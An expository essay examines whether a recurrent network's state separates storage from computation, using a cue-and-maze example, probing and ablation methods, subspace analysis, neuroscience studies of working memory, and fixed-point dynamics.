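# Separating memory from computation in a single recurrent state

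## The two jobs of a recurrent state in a partially observed task

A recurrent neural network is a neural network that takes in its input one step at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, its recurrent state, from each step to the next. The state after step $t$ is

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation that arrives at step $t$ and $F$ is the update, a function that training shapes and that then stays the same at every step. A readout $R$ turns the state into an output, $y_t = R(h_t)$, which for an agent is an action or an estimate of the reward that each action will bring. Only $h_{t-1}$ and $o_t$ enter the update, so whatever an agent saw or worked out earlier can affect a later action only by way of the state. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design for $F$, the new state is a blend of the old state and a freshly computed candidate, with learned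 gates that set the proportions for each unit. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors, a cell state and a hidden state, and both belong to its recurrent state.

An agent needs a recurrent state when it cannot see everything relevant to its decision. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, in which the current state of the world contains all the information needed to choose the best action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the world is in some state $s_t$, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which occurs with probability $O(o_t \mid s_t)$, so two situations that call for different actions can look identical. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues,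 2026) simulates an unmanned aircraft that has to reach its destination among other moving aircraft. Its sensors have a limited range, traffic reports refresh only now and then, and some reports drop out. An aircraft that was in range ten steps ago may therefore be on a collision course even if the agent no longer observes it.

An optimal agent may in principle need its entire history of observations and actions. That history grows with every step, so an agent that consults all of it does more work at each step. *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) identifies learning a scalable summary of the history as a central difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) keeps the work per step constant by having the agent update a summary incrementally after each action and observation.

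A good summary of the past omits much of it. Suau, He and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a warehouse robot on a 7-by-7 grid that earns a reward for each item it fetches, where every order expires eight steps after it appears. The robot has to track the time for each item, but its sensors don't show it. To infer the time, the robot must remember when each order was active and whether the robot was at the pick-up point, but it can forget the rest of its path. Training can produce this selectivity even when nothing explicitly requires it. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found that as a network learns to estimate the value of actions, its state comes to correlate with beliefs about the variables that matter for control and loses information about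 those that do not.

### Storage, computation and carried-over results

The item clocks are an unusual kind of memory because the robot never saw a clock, only orders appearing, and it counted. Storage, in the strict sense, means keeping information about observations that are no longer available. Computation means transforming information the agent already holds or observes into something more useful for action, such as a plan. The clocks are an example of a carried-over result, which is an intermediate product of the network's own earlier computation that it keeps for later steps.

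In a task from Allchin (2026), *When Does Reward Teach State?*, the result carried between steps is a single bit. The agent sees a stream of 0s and 1s. It chooses the symbol on about half of the steps, chance determines the rest, and it earns a reward only if the total number of 1s is even. The agent is never shown the running parity, so it has to remember it to influence the final one. At every step it also has to recompute the parity from the old parity and the new symbol, so a single update both stores and transforms the same bit.

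### A cue and a maze

The following task contains both jobs and is small enough to analyse by hand. An agent sees a red or blue cue at step 0, then nothing for four steps. At step 5 it sees a small maze for one step, including the walls, the agent's square, a red door and a blue door. The view then goes blank again. The agent has four moves, at steps 6 to 9, to reach the door of the cued colour, and it receives a reward if it gets there.

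| Step | In view | What the state must hold | What the agent must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cue | The colour, from now on | Nothing yet |
| 1–4 | Nothing | The colour | Nothing yet |
| 5 | Maze | The colour, and enough about the maze to act on it later | Which door matches; possibly some or all of the route |
| 6–9 | Nothing | Enough to fix the remaining moves | The next move, unless the agent already has it |

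Up to step 5 the agent has little choice but to hold one bit. After that, it could find the whole route at once and carry only that. Four moves in four possible directions make at most $4^4 = 256$ sequences, so the route fits in 8 bits, and the agent could drop both the colour and the maze. Or it could carry the colour, the maze and its current square, and work out one move at a time. This takes more memory (a 5-by-5 grid has 40 borders between neighbouring squares, each with or without a wall) but less computation in advance. The agent could also settle two moves early and leave two for later. Planning early relies on a carried-over result and planning late relies mostly on plain storage, but an observer who watched only the moves could not tell which the agent was doing.

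Existing definitions of memory in reinforcement learning do not tell them apart either. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, found researchers using the word for recall within a fixed window of recent steps, for recall from beyond that window, and for adaptation to new environments. Their own scheme rests on a "correlation horizon",

$$\xi = t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1,$$

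where an event starts at $t_e$ and ends $\Delta t$ steps later, and a decision at $t_r$ depends on it. Memory is short-term if $\xi$ is no larger than the number of steps the agent can process at once, and long-term if it is larger. They call memory declarative when an agent uses it within one episode of one environment, and procedural when it carries skills across episodes or environments. A recurrent network processes one step at a time. Its first move in the maze, at step 6, has a horizon of 7 to the cue and 2 to the maze, so both count as long-term declarative memory. But the horizons are the same whether a map or a finished route crosses the gap.

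Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, distinguish a memory model, which summarizes the history, from a policy, which acts on the summary. They warn that an agent's total reward does not separate the quality of the memory model from that of the policy, and they compare each agent's reward on fully and partially observable versions of a task. The difference measures how much reward the agent loses by having to infer what it cannot see. This comparison is useful for judging whole agents, but in the maze task an agent could do all its route-finding inside the recurrent network, and all of it would then count as memory under their distinction.

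### Why training leaves the roles unassigned

A standard training objective is the expected sum of discounted rewards, $J = \mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The learning algorithm changes the weights to raise $J$. Two networks that make the same moves get the same $J$, regardless of where each stores the colour or when each finds the route. The size of the state, the starting weights and the ease of learning may favour one arrangement, but the objective has no term that assigns roles to units.

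A standard recurrent network combines the two jobs because, as Suau and colleagues observe, the vector used to choose the current action also feeds the next update, so information that matters only now ends up in memory as well. In their view, the network can either ignore such information and estimate values badly, or process it and clutter its memory. Their alternative runs a non-recurrent channel alongside a small recurrent one that receives only what the agent has to remember. This separates information needed now from information needed later, but it would not separate the two jobs in the maze task, where the maze vanishes before the first move and everything the agent does with it later has to pass through the recurrent channel.

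Storage may not need training. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent weights of agents at their random starting values and trained only the layers around them. In one of their tasks, which closely resembles the first half of the maze task, the agent sees a one-bit cue at the start, receives zeros for a long delay and must then report the cue, with no unit set aside to store it. Agents with frozen and trained GRUs both succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps. With a linear recurrent unit, whose state is a running sum of all past inputs that fade and rotate with age, the frozen version reached 256 steps and the trained version 512.

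However, when Wang and colleagues also froze the small mixing layers that follow each linear unit and use what the state holds, the average score over 18 other tasks fell from 0.464 to 0.392. They also cite earlier work in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at several counting tasks. Those failures fit the idea that random dynamics can supply storage more easily than carried-over results, but they come from a single training set-up. None of this shows how a fully trained network arranges its state.

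### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small model that an analyst trains to read some quantity from a network's activations. For the maze task the analyst would run many episodes, record $h_7$ in each, label it with the colour of the cue, and fit

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_7 + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. The probe succeeds if it names the colour in fresh episodes more often than a guesser who always picks the most common answer. Analysts keep probes simple for a reason. A powerful probe that had access to the colour and the maze could find the route by itself, and would then "decode" a plan that the agent never made.

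A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Early work largely assumed that it did, as Belinkov (2021) noted in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a tiny network that receives three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$, and whose three internal units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output depends only on the middle unit, so a probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit even though changing that unit doesn't affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in larger networks that count objects in images. Some activations carried the count without affecting the answer, while others affected the answer although probes recovered little from them.

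So a probe might find the colour in $h_7$ for several reasons. The agent may be a late planner that still needs the colour. It may have planned at step 5 and failed to erase the colour, leaving what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information. Or the probe may be detecting the route, since a left turn predicts red if the red door was on the left in most training mazes. Similarly, a probe for the next move cannot distinguish a move that the agent chose at step 5 and kept from one that it has just worked out. This is true even when researchers have decoded a plan and altered it by intervention, as in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirming those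 hypotheses by other means.

### Ablation

The other common method is ablation, in which the analyst removes or overwrites part of the activity, lets the network run on, and measures what behaviour it loses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied ablation to a probe for truthfulness in a language model. Removing features that both the probe and the model's answer depended on flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features flipped 6% when only the probe relied on them, and 1% when they were chosen at random.

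Ablation has its own pitfalls. The analyst has to replace the missing activity with something, such as zeros, an average or values from another episode. The outcome can depend on that choice, on the measure of behaviour and on the baseline, as shown by the earlier work reviewed in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026). The damage may also not be specific to the task being studied. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the components that language models rely on for each of six tasks. Ablating these usually did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and type. But ablating a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's components, or 5.4 points more when they used a different method to pick the components. The damage was specific when they worked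 with individual neurons instead of whole blocks. A small loss also doesn't prove that a part was unused, because ablation can activate a backup that was previously inactive, as Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found in transformers, which are not recurrent.

Recurrence adds a complication because a change to the state at one step feeds into every later update. A changed state also leads to different actions, which lead to different observations. To separate these two effects, Conrad and colleagues replayed an undisturbed flight but inserted the state from a flight in which a supervisor had temporarily taken over the controls, so that only the state differed. In the maze task, the view stays blank, so different actions can't change the observations, and the timing of an ablation is informative. Erasing the colour at step 3 ruins every agent's performance, while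 erasing it at step 7 ruins the late planner's but doesn't affect the early planner's.

### What would count as a split

Two variants of the maze task would help to test whether a trained recurrent state can be divided into one part that accounts for storage and another that accounts for computation. In a recall variant, the agent sees the cue, waits, and names the colour at step 9. In a route variant, the cue and the maze stay in view throughout, so the agent must find a route but doesn't need to remember anything it can no longer see. A split would show up as a double dissociation, in which one ablation impairs recall but not route-finding and another does the reverse. Each ablation should impair its target task clearly more than a random ablation of equal size does. The division should also hold for new mazes and at other steps.

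A split would be less likely if every ablation that harmed one job harmed the other in proportion, or if the directions that hold the colour in one maze did route-finding in the next. If erasing the colour at step 3 ruins the route, that shows only that route-finding needs the colour as an input, and the two jobs could still use different parts of the state. A failed search among linear subspaces also doesn't rule out a split of some other form.

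Results carried over between updates make the test harder to interpret. An agent that takes several updates to find a route has to store its half-finished route between them, even with the maze in full view, so the route variant also requires memory. An ablation that weakened the state's overall ability to store information would impair performance on both variants. Whether that counts against a split between memory and computation depends on which of the two the half-finished route belongs to. Computation produces it, but the state stores it between updates, so two analysts with the same data could reach different verdicts.

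Four views differ on how the two jobs are related. The first is that they occupy separate parts of the state, so the right set of directions would isolate the colour from whatever finds the route. The second is that they differ in their dynamics, with the state staying still when it stores and moving when it computes, even if both jobs use the same units. The third is that memory is part of processing, as in a belief update, which combines each new observation with an old summary and has no separate act of storing. The fourth is that the distinction depends on the description, so the same network divides differently, or not at all, depending on the variables and timescale the analyst chooses.

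## The view that the two jobs occupy separate parts of the state

A recurrent state has to take in new observations while it holds old ones, and the new can overwrite the old. Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, study this problem in the brain, where the pathways that encode a memory keep receiving new sensations. One remedy is to keep the memory in a part of the state that new input and ongoing computation do not disturb. This separation would also make it easier to reuse what has been learned. If the colour of the cue is always stored in the same part of the state, an agent in the maze task can apply one route-finding procedure to either colour and any maze, instead of learning each combination separately.

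A part of the state can be a subspace rather than a group of units. The state of a network with 100 units is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and a subspace is a set of directions in that space. One direction can involve every unit, so two subspaces can be at right angles even if they share all their units.

### What the split requires

The view can be written as a sum,

$$h = P_M h + P_C h,$$

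where $P_M$ is a projection, a matrix that keeps the part of the state lying in the memory subspace and discards the rest, and $P_C$ does the same for the computation subspace. The two projections add up to the identity matrix, and applying one after the other leaves nothing ($P_M P_C = P_C P_M = 0$).

This equation has no empirical content by itself, because it holds for any subspace and its complement, including ones that an analyst picks at random. The content comes from three further conditions. Past observations, such as the colour of the cue, must decode from $m = P_M h$. Intermediate results, such as a half-finished route, must decode from $c = P_C h$. And the update must pass information between the two only through terms that the analyst can identify:

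$$m_t = f\big(m_{t-1}, o_t, w(c_{t-1})\big), \qquad c_t = g\big(c_{t-1}, o_t, r(m_{t-1})\big).$$

Here $r$ is what the computation reads from memory and $w$ is what it writes back. If $r$ and $w$ could carry everything, the third condition would rule nothing out, so the view requires both to be narrow. In the maze task, $r$ might carry the colour and the walls, and $w$ might carry nothing until the agent has found its route.

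### An example with two numbers

Suppose that the memory part and the computation part are one number each, that the update is linear, and that no new input arrives. Let $m = 1$ stand for a red cue and $m = -1$ for a blue one, and let $c$ start at 0. With zeros off the diagonal, the update might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} m_t \\ c_t \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} m_{t-1} \\ c_{t-1} \end{pmatrix}.$$

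After a red cue, $m$ stays at 1 and $c$ stays at 0 forever. The separation is perfect, but an agent whose moves depend on $c$ cannot use the colour, because it never reaches $c$.

Setting the lower left entry, the read term, to 0.5 gives $c_t = 0.5\,m_{t-1} + 0.5\,c_{t-1}$. The computation part then goes through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 on its way to 1. Resetting $c$ to zero leaves $m$ unchanged, and $c$ climbs back. Resetting $m$ to zero loses the colour permanently, and $c$ then halves at every step. A defender of separate parts would be satisfied with this network, since information flows only from $m$ to $c$, through one known entry.

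With both off-diagonal entries present, the picture changes:

$$\begin{pmatrix} m_t \\ c_t \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} m_{t-1} \\ c_{t-1} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from $(1, 0)$, the state moves to $(0.9, 0.5)$, then $(0.86, 0.70)$, and both numbers settle at about 0.83. The update preserves $(5m + c)/6$ exactly, and this quantity belongs to neither part alone. If the analyst erases $c$ after the first step, both numbers settle at 0.75 instead of 0.83, so damage to the "computation" part permanently alters the memory. The analyst could choose new axes along which the off-diagonal entries vanish, but the labels $m$ and $c$ would not refer to those axes.

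In a trained network, the nonlinearity can also make memory and computation affect each other. A simple recurrent network has the update $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U o_t)$, where tanh squeezes each unit's input into the range from −1 to 1. If memory and computation share units, a large $m$ pushes those units towards their limits and weakens their response to $c$. This happens even if both off-diagonal blocks of the weight matrix $W$ are zero. An analyst can measure the effective blocks at any moment from the derivatives $\partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$, but they change with the state and the observation. A split that holds during the blank steps before the maze appears may therefore fail once the maze is in view.

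### How analysts look for the subspaces

The most direct method is regression, which models each unit's activity as a weighted sum of task variables. The weights for one variable across all units give the directions in which that variable moves the state. Regression can also predict the variable from the state, which yields a linear probe. A probe's weights can serve as an axis too, although they may include directions that help only by cancelling noise. Regression assumes that the analyst has chosen the right variables and, in its simplest form, that their effects are additive.

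Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activity varies most, whatever the cause. Demixed principal component analysis first divides the average activity into portions due to each task variable, to time and to their combinations, and then fits a few directions to reconstruct each portion. This method requires episodes in which the variables vary independently. If the red door were always on the left, averaging could not separate the effect of the cue's colour from the effect of the correct door's side.

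The analyst can also train the projection by intervention. In the maze task, this means running one episode with a red cue and one with a blue cue, and replacing part of the first state with the same part of the second:

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{red}} + P\,(h_{\text{blue}} - h_{\text{red}}).$$

The analyst adjusts $P$ until the agent goes to the blue door of the maze it actually saw. Success depends on behaviour, so this method, unlike the other two, tests whether the network uses the subspace. But the analyst must predict the right behaviour after every swap, which is easy for the colour and much harder for a half-finished route. A flexible search may also find directions that steer the network but that the network does not normally use.

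### Rotated memories in the auditory cortex

The best-known biological evidence comes from regression-like methods. Libby and Buschman (2019), in *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations*, recorded 522 neurons in the auditory cortex of seven mice over four days. The mice had no task to perform and heard 1,500 four-chord sequences per day. Each sequence opened with chords A and B or X and Y. The third chord was the one the opening predicted (C after AB, and a different chord, C*, after XY) on 68% of trials and the wrong one on 20%.

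Libby and Buschman trained a linear classifier to tell A from X while the chord was playing, and took the direction that best separated the two as a sensory axis. They did the same for C and C*. The two axes were roughly perpendicular at first, at 94 degrees, but the angle had narrowed to 77 degrees by day 4. This narrowing let the opening chord evoke activity for the chord that usually followed. It also let the third chord overwrite the first, so after an unexpected third chord, the activity along the A/X sensory axis indicated the wrong opening chord.

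A second classifier, trained on activity during the third chord, could still recover the true opening. It did so along a memory axis that was at 94 degrees to the sensory axis for C and C* on day 4. So the brain kept an accurate record in a direction that the incoming sound barely affected.

The same neurons did both the sensing and the remembering, rather than a separate population doing each. "Stable" neurons kept their preference for A or X throughout the sequence, while "switching" neurons reversed theirs. Two imaginary neurons show why this is enough to produce a rotation. If both prefer A at first, the difference between A and X points along $(1, 1)$. If the second neuron then reverses, the difference points along $(1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to the original direction. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Rotates Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021), models built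 by the two researchers achieved this rotation with fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives.

This experiment gives some support, but incomplete support, to the view that the two jobs occupy separate parts of the state. It separates a past sound from a present one, but the view is that stored information is separate from the work done on it. The mice also made no choices, so their behaviour could not show whether they used the memory axis.

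### Subspaces for items in a sequence

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, gave two macaques a task that did require memory. The monkeys saw two or three dots flash in turn at any of six places on a ring, waited 2.5 to 4 seconds, and then looked at the places in the same order. The researchers imaged 5,325 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain. They used regression to estimate how each neuron responded to every pairing of a place with a position in the sequence, such as "place 5, shown first". Three-dot sequences have 18 such pairings, each with its own direction in the space of neural activity. The researchers then used principal component analysis to reduce the six directions for each position in the sequence to a plane.

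In the first monkey, the three planes were nearly perpendicular to one another, and within each plane the six places formed a ring like the one on the screen. The second monkey showed the same geometry for two dots and a weaker version for three. The neural state during the delay was close to a sum of three parts, one per dot. In the recordings that passed the test, these parts were reusable across sequences. Classifiers trained on some sequences worked on others left out of training, and those trained on two-dot sequences worked on three-dot ones. When a monkey got one dot right and the others wrong, the part for the correct dot could still be intact.

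The neurons again overlapped: in the first monkey, between 32% and 38% of them contributed to each plane, and many responded most strongly to a different place depending on the position in the sequence. The planes also overlapped slightly, especially for neighbouring positions, and Xie and colleagues suggest that this explains why monkeys tended to swap neighbouring dots. *Balancing flexibility and interference in working memory* (2021), a review, describes such interference as a drawback of distributed codes and a reason why working memory holds so little.

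A more serious problem for a fixed $P_M$ is that the subspace that held the memory seems to have done so only while the monkeys were waiting. The classifiers for the delay worked throughout it, but they did not carry over to the periods when the dots appeared or when the monkeys responded.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex*, followed the flow of information more closely by recording 6,790 neurons in three macaques with electrodes. The monkeys saw a sequence of dots and had to touch their locations in the order shown or in reverse. Each location first became decodable in a sensory subspace shared by all positions in the sequence, and slightly later in a memory subspace specific to its position. It faded from the sensory subspace about 300 milliseconds after the dot disappeared, but stayed in the memory subspace.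 On trials when the sensory signal for a dot was strong, the later memory signal for that dot tended to be strong too. This looks like an identifiable term in the state's update, although the correlation does not prove that the sensory signal feeds the memory signal.

Reordering a sequence is closer to computation. In Tian, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, monkeys memorised a sequence of places, and a cue then told them whether to keep or reverse it. When they had to reverse it, the places moved between the memory subspaces by way of two temporary ones, much as a programmer swaps two variables. According to an account by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the content of each memory subspace is copied into a temporary subspace, the memory subspace is cleared, and the other's content is then copied in from the other temporary subspace.

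The temporary subspaces in the swap can support either side. They were active only during the manipulation, so a defender could assign them to $P_C$, but they also briefly held a place, which is storage. The half-finished route in the maze task and the "path channels" in which one Sokoban-playing agent keeps its planned moves are ambiguous in the same way. All these findings also come from recordings, which cannot supply a double dissociation. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory* that the timing of spikes relative to a slow brain rhythm was linked to particular memory subspaces, and that this link broke down when monkeys made errors, but this evidence tying the subspaces to behaviour is only correlational.

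### Mixed selectivity

A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to more than one variable. Mixed selectivity is the usual objection to separate parts, but the rotated memories in mice show that the parts can be separate even when they share neurons. The objection is stronger if the mixing is nonlinear, meaning that the response to a combination of variables is not the sum of the responses to each one. In that case $h$ contains a term that depends jointly on memory and current work, which does not fit naturally into a simple sum of a memory part and a current-work part.

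The maze task needs such a term. Let $s = 1$ for a red cue and $-1$ for a blue one, and let $q = 1$ if the red door is on the left and $-1$ if it is on the right. The correct door is on the left exactly when $sq = 1$. No weighted sum of $s$ and $q$ gets all four cases right, so the agent has to compute the product $sq$ somewhere.

If a defender assigns the product $sq$ and the layout $q$ to the computation part, that part also contains the colour, because $s = (sq) \times q$. When all four cases are equally common, a linear probe on $c$ cannot detect the colour, but a probe that can multiply recovers it perfectly. Choosing a different subspace would not help, because the answer depends on the memory and so carries information about it. The claim that past observations decode only from $P_M h$ can hold at most for linear probes, or as a claim about which copy of the colour the agent later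 uses.

### Storage in synapses

The two jobs might instead occupy different physical variables. In the brain, activity can briefly change the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, and the change can outlast the activity. A model of this carries two sets of numbers from step to step, activities $a$ and synaptic strengths $z$:

$$a_t = F(a_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad z_t = G(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

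The model's design already divides the recurrent state into two sets and specifies how each affects the other, so the analyst does not have to search for a projection here.

In *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022) trained about 2,000 networks to remember an object over a delay and then pick it out. Some networks had changeable synapses and the rest had fixed ones. In networks with fixed synapses, a decoder could read the object from activity throughout the delay. In those with changeable synapses, decoding from activity became less accurate once the object had gone, but decoding from the synapses stayed accurate. A monkey that did the same task with about 99% accuracy resembled the networks with changeable synapses, since its prefrontal activity carried information about the object for only about a second.

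Changeable synapses also made simple networks more robust to damage. Networks that had them still performed well after the researchers removed up to half of their connections at random, while networks with fixed synapses deteriorated badly after losing 10–20%. But LSTMs and GRUs, which have no changeable synapses, were the most robust. Robustness is therefore weak evidence that a network needs to store information outside its activity.

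In *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory*, Masse, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained networks with changeable synapses on several tasks. The synapses could hold information over a short delay with little sustained activity. When a task required the network to manipulate what it remembered, sustained activity emerged, and it increased with the amount of manipulation required. X.-J. Wang (2021), a neuroscientist at New York University, similarly argues that silent synaptic storage suits passive traces but not working memory, which has to transform information when no stimulus is present.

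Wang means this as an objection to silent storage, but it is also some of the best support for the idea of separate parts, with synapses storing information and activity computing with it. However, the same information is stored in different places depending on what the task requires of it. In their review, *Reevaluating the Role of Persistent Neural Activity in Short-Term Memory*, Masse, Rosen and Freedman (2020) call the storage mechanism "inextricably linked" with the demands of the task. An analyst who located the colour in the recall variant of the maze task could therefore look in the wrong place in the full task. The finding also does not transfer directly to standard agents, because their weights stay fixed during an episode.

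### When separate codes should emerge

Two lines of theory give conditions under which a network should separate the variables it represents. These conditions matter because separate parts would be of little use to an analyst if they arose only occasionally, by accident of training.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, consider a network that receives noisy observations of an unknown point $x^*$ in $D$ dimensions. The network must answer many yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a straight boundary the point lies on. They prove that if it gives the correct probability for every answer, its state must hold an estimate of $x^*$, provided there are at least $D$ questions and the boundaries point in enough different directions. A probability of 0.5 means the estimate lies on the boundary, and a probability near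 1 means it lies far to one side, so each probability gives the estimate's distance from a boundary. In a plane, the distances from two non-parallel boundaries determine where the estimate is. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1 and would not give a distance.

If the outputs pass through a standard S-shaped function, a linear probe can approximately recover the estimate. If there are also many more questions than dimensions, the estimate's coordinates lie along perpendicular directions. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks that behaved as the theory predicts, although individual units remained mixed.

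Dorrell and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, ask the stricter question of when single neurons specialise. They assume that activity cannot be negative and that it uses energy. A neuron that encodes a variable ranging from −1 to 1 then needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going below zero. One that encodes the sum of two such variables needs a baseline of 2 if both can be at their lowest together. If the sum never falls below −1, a baseline of 1 is enough and mixing takes less energy. Whether neurons mix or specialise therefore depends on which combinations of values occur, and the variables do not have to be statistically independent for neurons to specialise.

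In the maze task, this theory would favour separate units for the colour and the layout if every colour appeared with every layout. But GRU and LSTM units can take negative values, and a reward objective usually does not penalise activity, so an ordinary agent does not meet its assumptions. Both theories also concern variables in the world. A network could keep the colour and the layout completely separate and still use the same directions to store and compute with each one.

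### Building the separation in

Gallistel and King, in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), argue that computation in general requires this separation. A brain often has to combine facts it acquired at different times, and it cannot have a response prepared for every combination. It therefore needs a memory that can hold a value until some later computation needs to read it. They contrast this with a machine in which past events only change the current state, so that information is available only to processes already provided for in the wiring. One of their main examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then heads straight home, so it must have kept track of its position.

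The argument is strongest when the range of tasks is open-ended. The maze task requires storing only the colour and a few dozen bits about the maze, which a fixed recurrent state can hold without addressable memory. The ant also fits the argument poorly, because its running position is a sum that each step both updates and carries forward, like the parity bit in Allchin's task.

Engineers have built networks of the kind that Gallistel and King describe, such as the Neural Turing Machine, in which a controller network reads from and writes to a separate table of numbers. The design doesn't restrict either one to a single job, since a recurrent controller can also keep a memory in its own state, and the table can hold intermediate results.

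The two-channel design of Suau and colleagues, called influence-aware memory, makes a more modest division. With $D(o_t)$ for the part of the observation that enters the recurrent channel, the two channels are:

$$x_t = F_{\text{fnn}}(o_t), \qquad d_t = F_{\text{rnn}}\big(d_{t-1}, D(o_t)\big).$$

The agent chooses its action from $x_t$ and $d_t$ together. The selected variables should be ones whose history contains all the information the past holds about the hidden part of the world. A designer can choose them by hand, or the agent can learn a narrow filter, which isn't guaranteed to find the right ones. Suau and colleagues report that agents with this design learned faster and scored higher than agents with standard recurrent networks.

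Their result suggests that it helps to keep short-lived details out of memory. But the recurrent part still computes as well as stores, since in the warehouse it has to keep the item clocks running.

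## The view that storing and computing are different kinds of dynamics

On this view, a network stores information when some aspect of its state persists from one update to the next, and computes when its state moves somewhere new. Overlapping populations of neurons can do the two jobs, because the jobs differ in their dynamics rather than their location.

If this view is right, the state in the maze task should stay nearly still during the blank steps 1 to 4, at one of two places depending on the colour, and then move when the maze appears. An analyst can check this without first deciding which directions belong to memory. The usual method is to treat the trained network as a dynamical system, a rule that turns each state into the next, and search for states that the rule leaves unchanged.

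### Finding the states that stay still

A fixed point is a state $h^*$ for which $F(h^*, x) = h^*$ while the analyst holds the input at a constant value $x$. To study a memory, the analyst usually sets $x$ to whatever the network receives while it waits, such as a blank view. The search method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. For a network that updates in discrete steps, it minimises

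$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2,$$

which is half the squared distance that the state would travel in one update. Their own networks changed continuously, so they used speed in place of distance per step.

The analyst runs the network on its task, records the states it visits, and picks several hundred of them as starting points. From each one, an optimiser adjusts $h$ to lower $q$, with the weights fixed. The result is a fixed point if $q$ reaches zero, or a slow point, where the state drifts slowly, if $q$ is small but not zero. Minimising $q$ finds both stable fixed points, which attract all nearby states, and saddles, which attract states along some directions and repel them along others. Running the network until it stopped would find only the stable fixed points.

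A single unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ illustrates what the search finds. Starting from 0.5, the unit goes to 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95, and settles near 0.96. Starting from −0.5, it settles near −0.96. A third fixed point, at 0, is unstable, so the slightest push moves the unit away from it. At $h = 0.5$, $q$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.76 - 0.5)^2 \approx 0.034$, and it is zero at the three fixed points. If red pushes the unit to one side of zero and blue pushes it to the other, the unit can hold the colour of the cue for as long as the view stays blank.

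### Eigenvalues and time constants

The next step is to replace the network near each fixed point with a linear approximation. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives $\partial F/\partial h$ at $h^*$. A small deviation $\delta$ from the fixed point then changes as

$$\delta_t \approx J\,\delta_{t-1}.$$

An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction in which $J$ only rescales the deviation, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. After $t$ steps, the size of a deviation in that direction changes by a factor of $|\lambda|^t$, so the deviation shrinks if $|\lambda| < 1$ and grows if $|\lambda| > 1$. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the deviation rotate as it shrinks or grows. The eigenvalues do not depend on the axes used to describe the state.

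For a shrinking deviation, setting $|\lambda|^t = e^{-t/\tau}$ gives the time constant

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|},$$

the number of steps in which the deviation falls to about 37% of its original size.

| $\lvert\lambda\rvert$ | Time constant in steps | Left after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 95% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 99.5% |

In the maze task, the cue appears five steps before the maze, so a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99 would preserve almost all of the colour signal, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.5 would lose nearly all of it.

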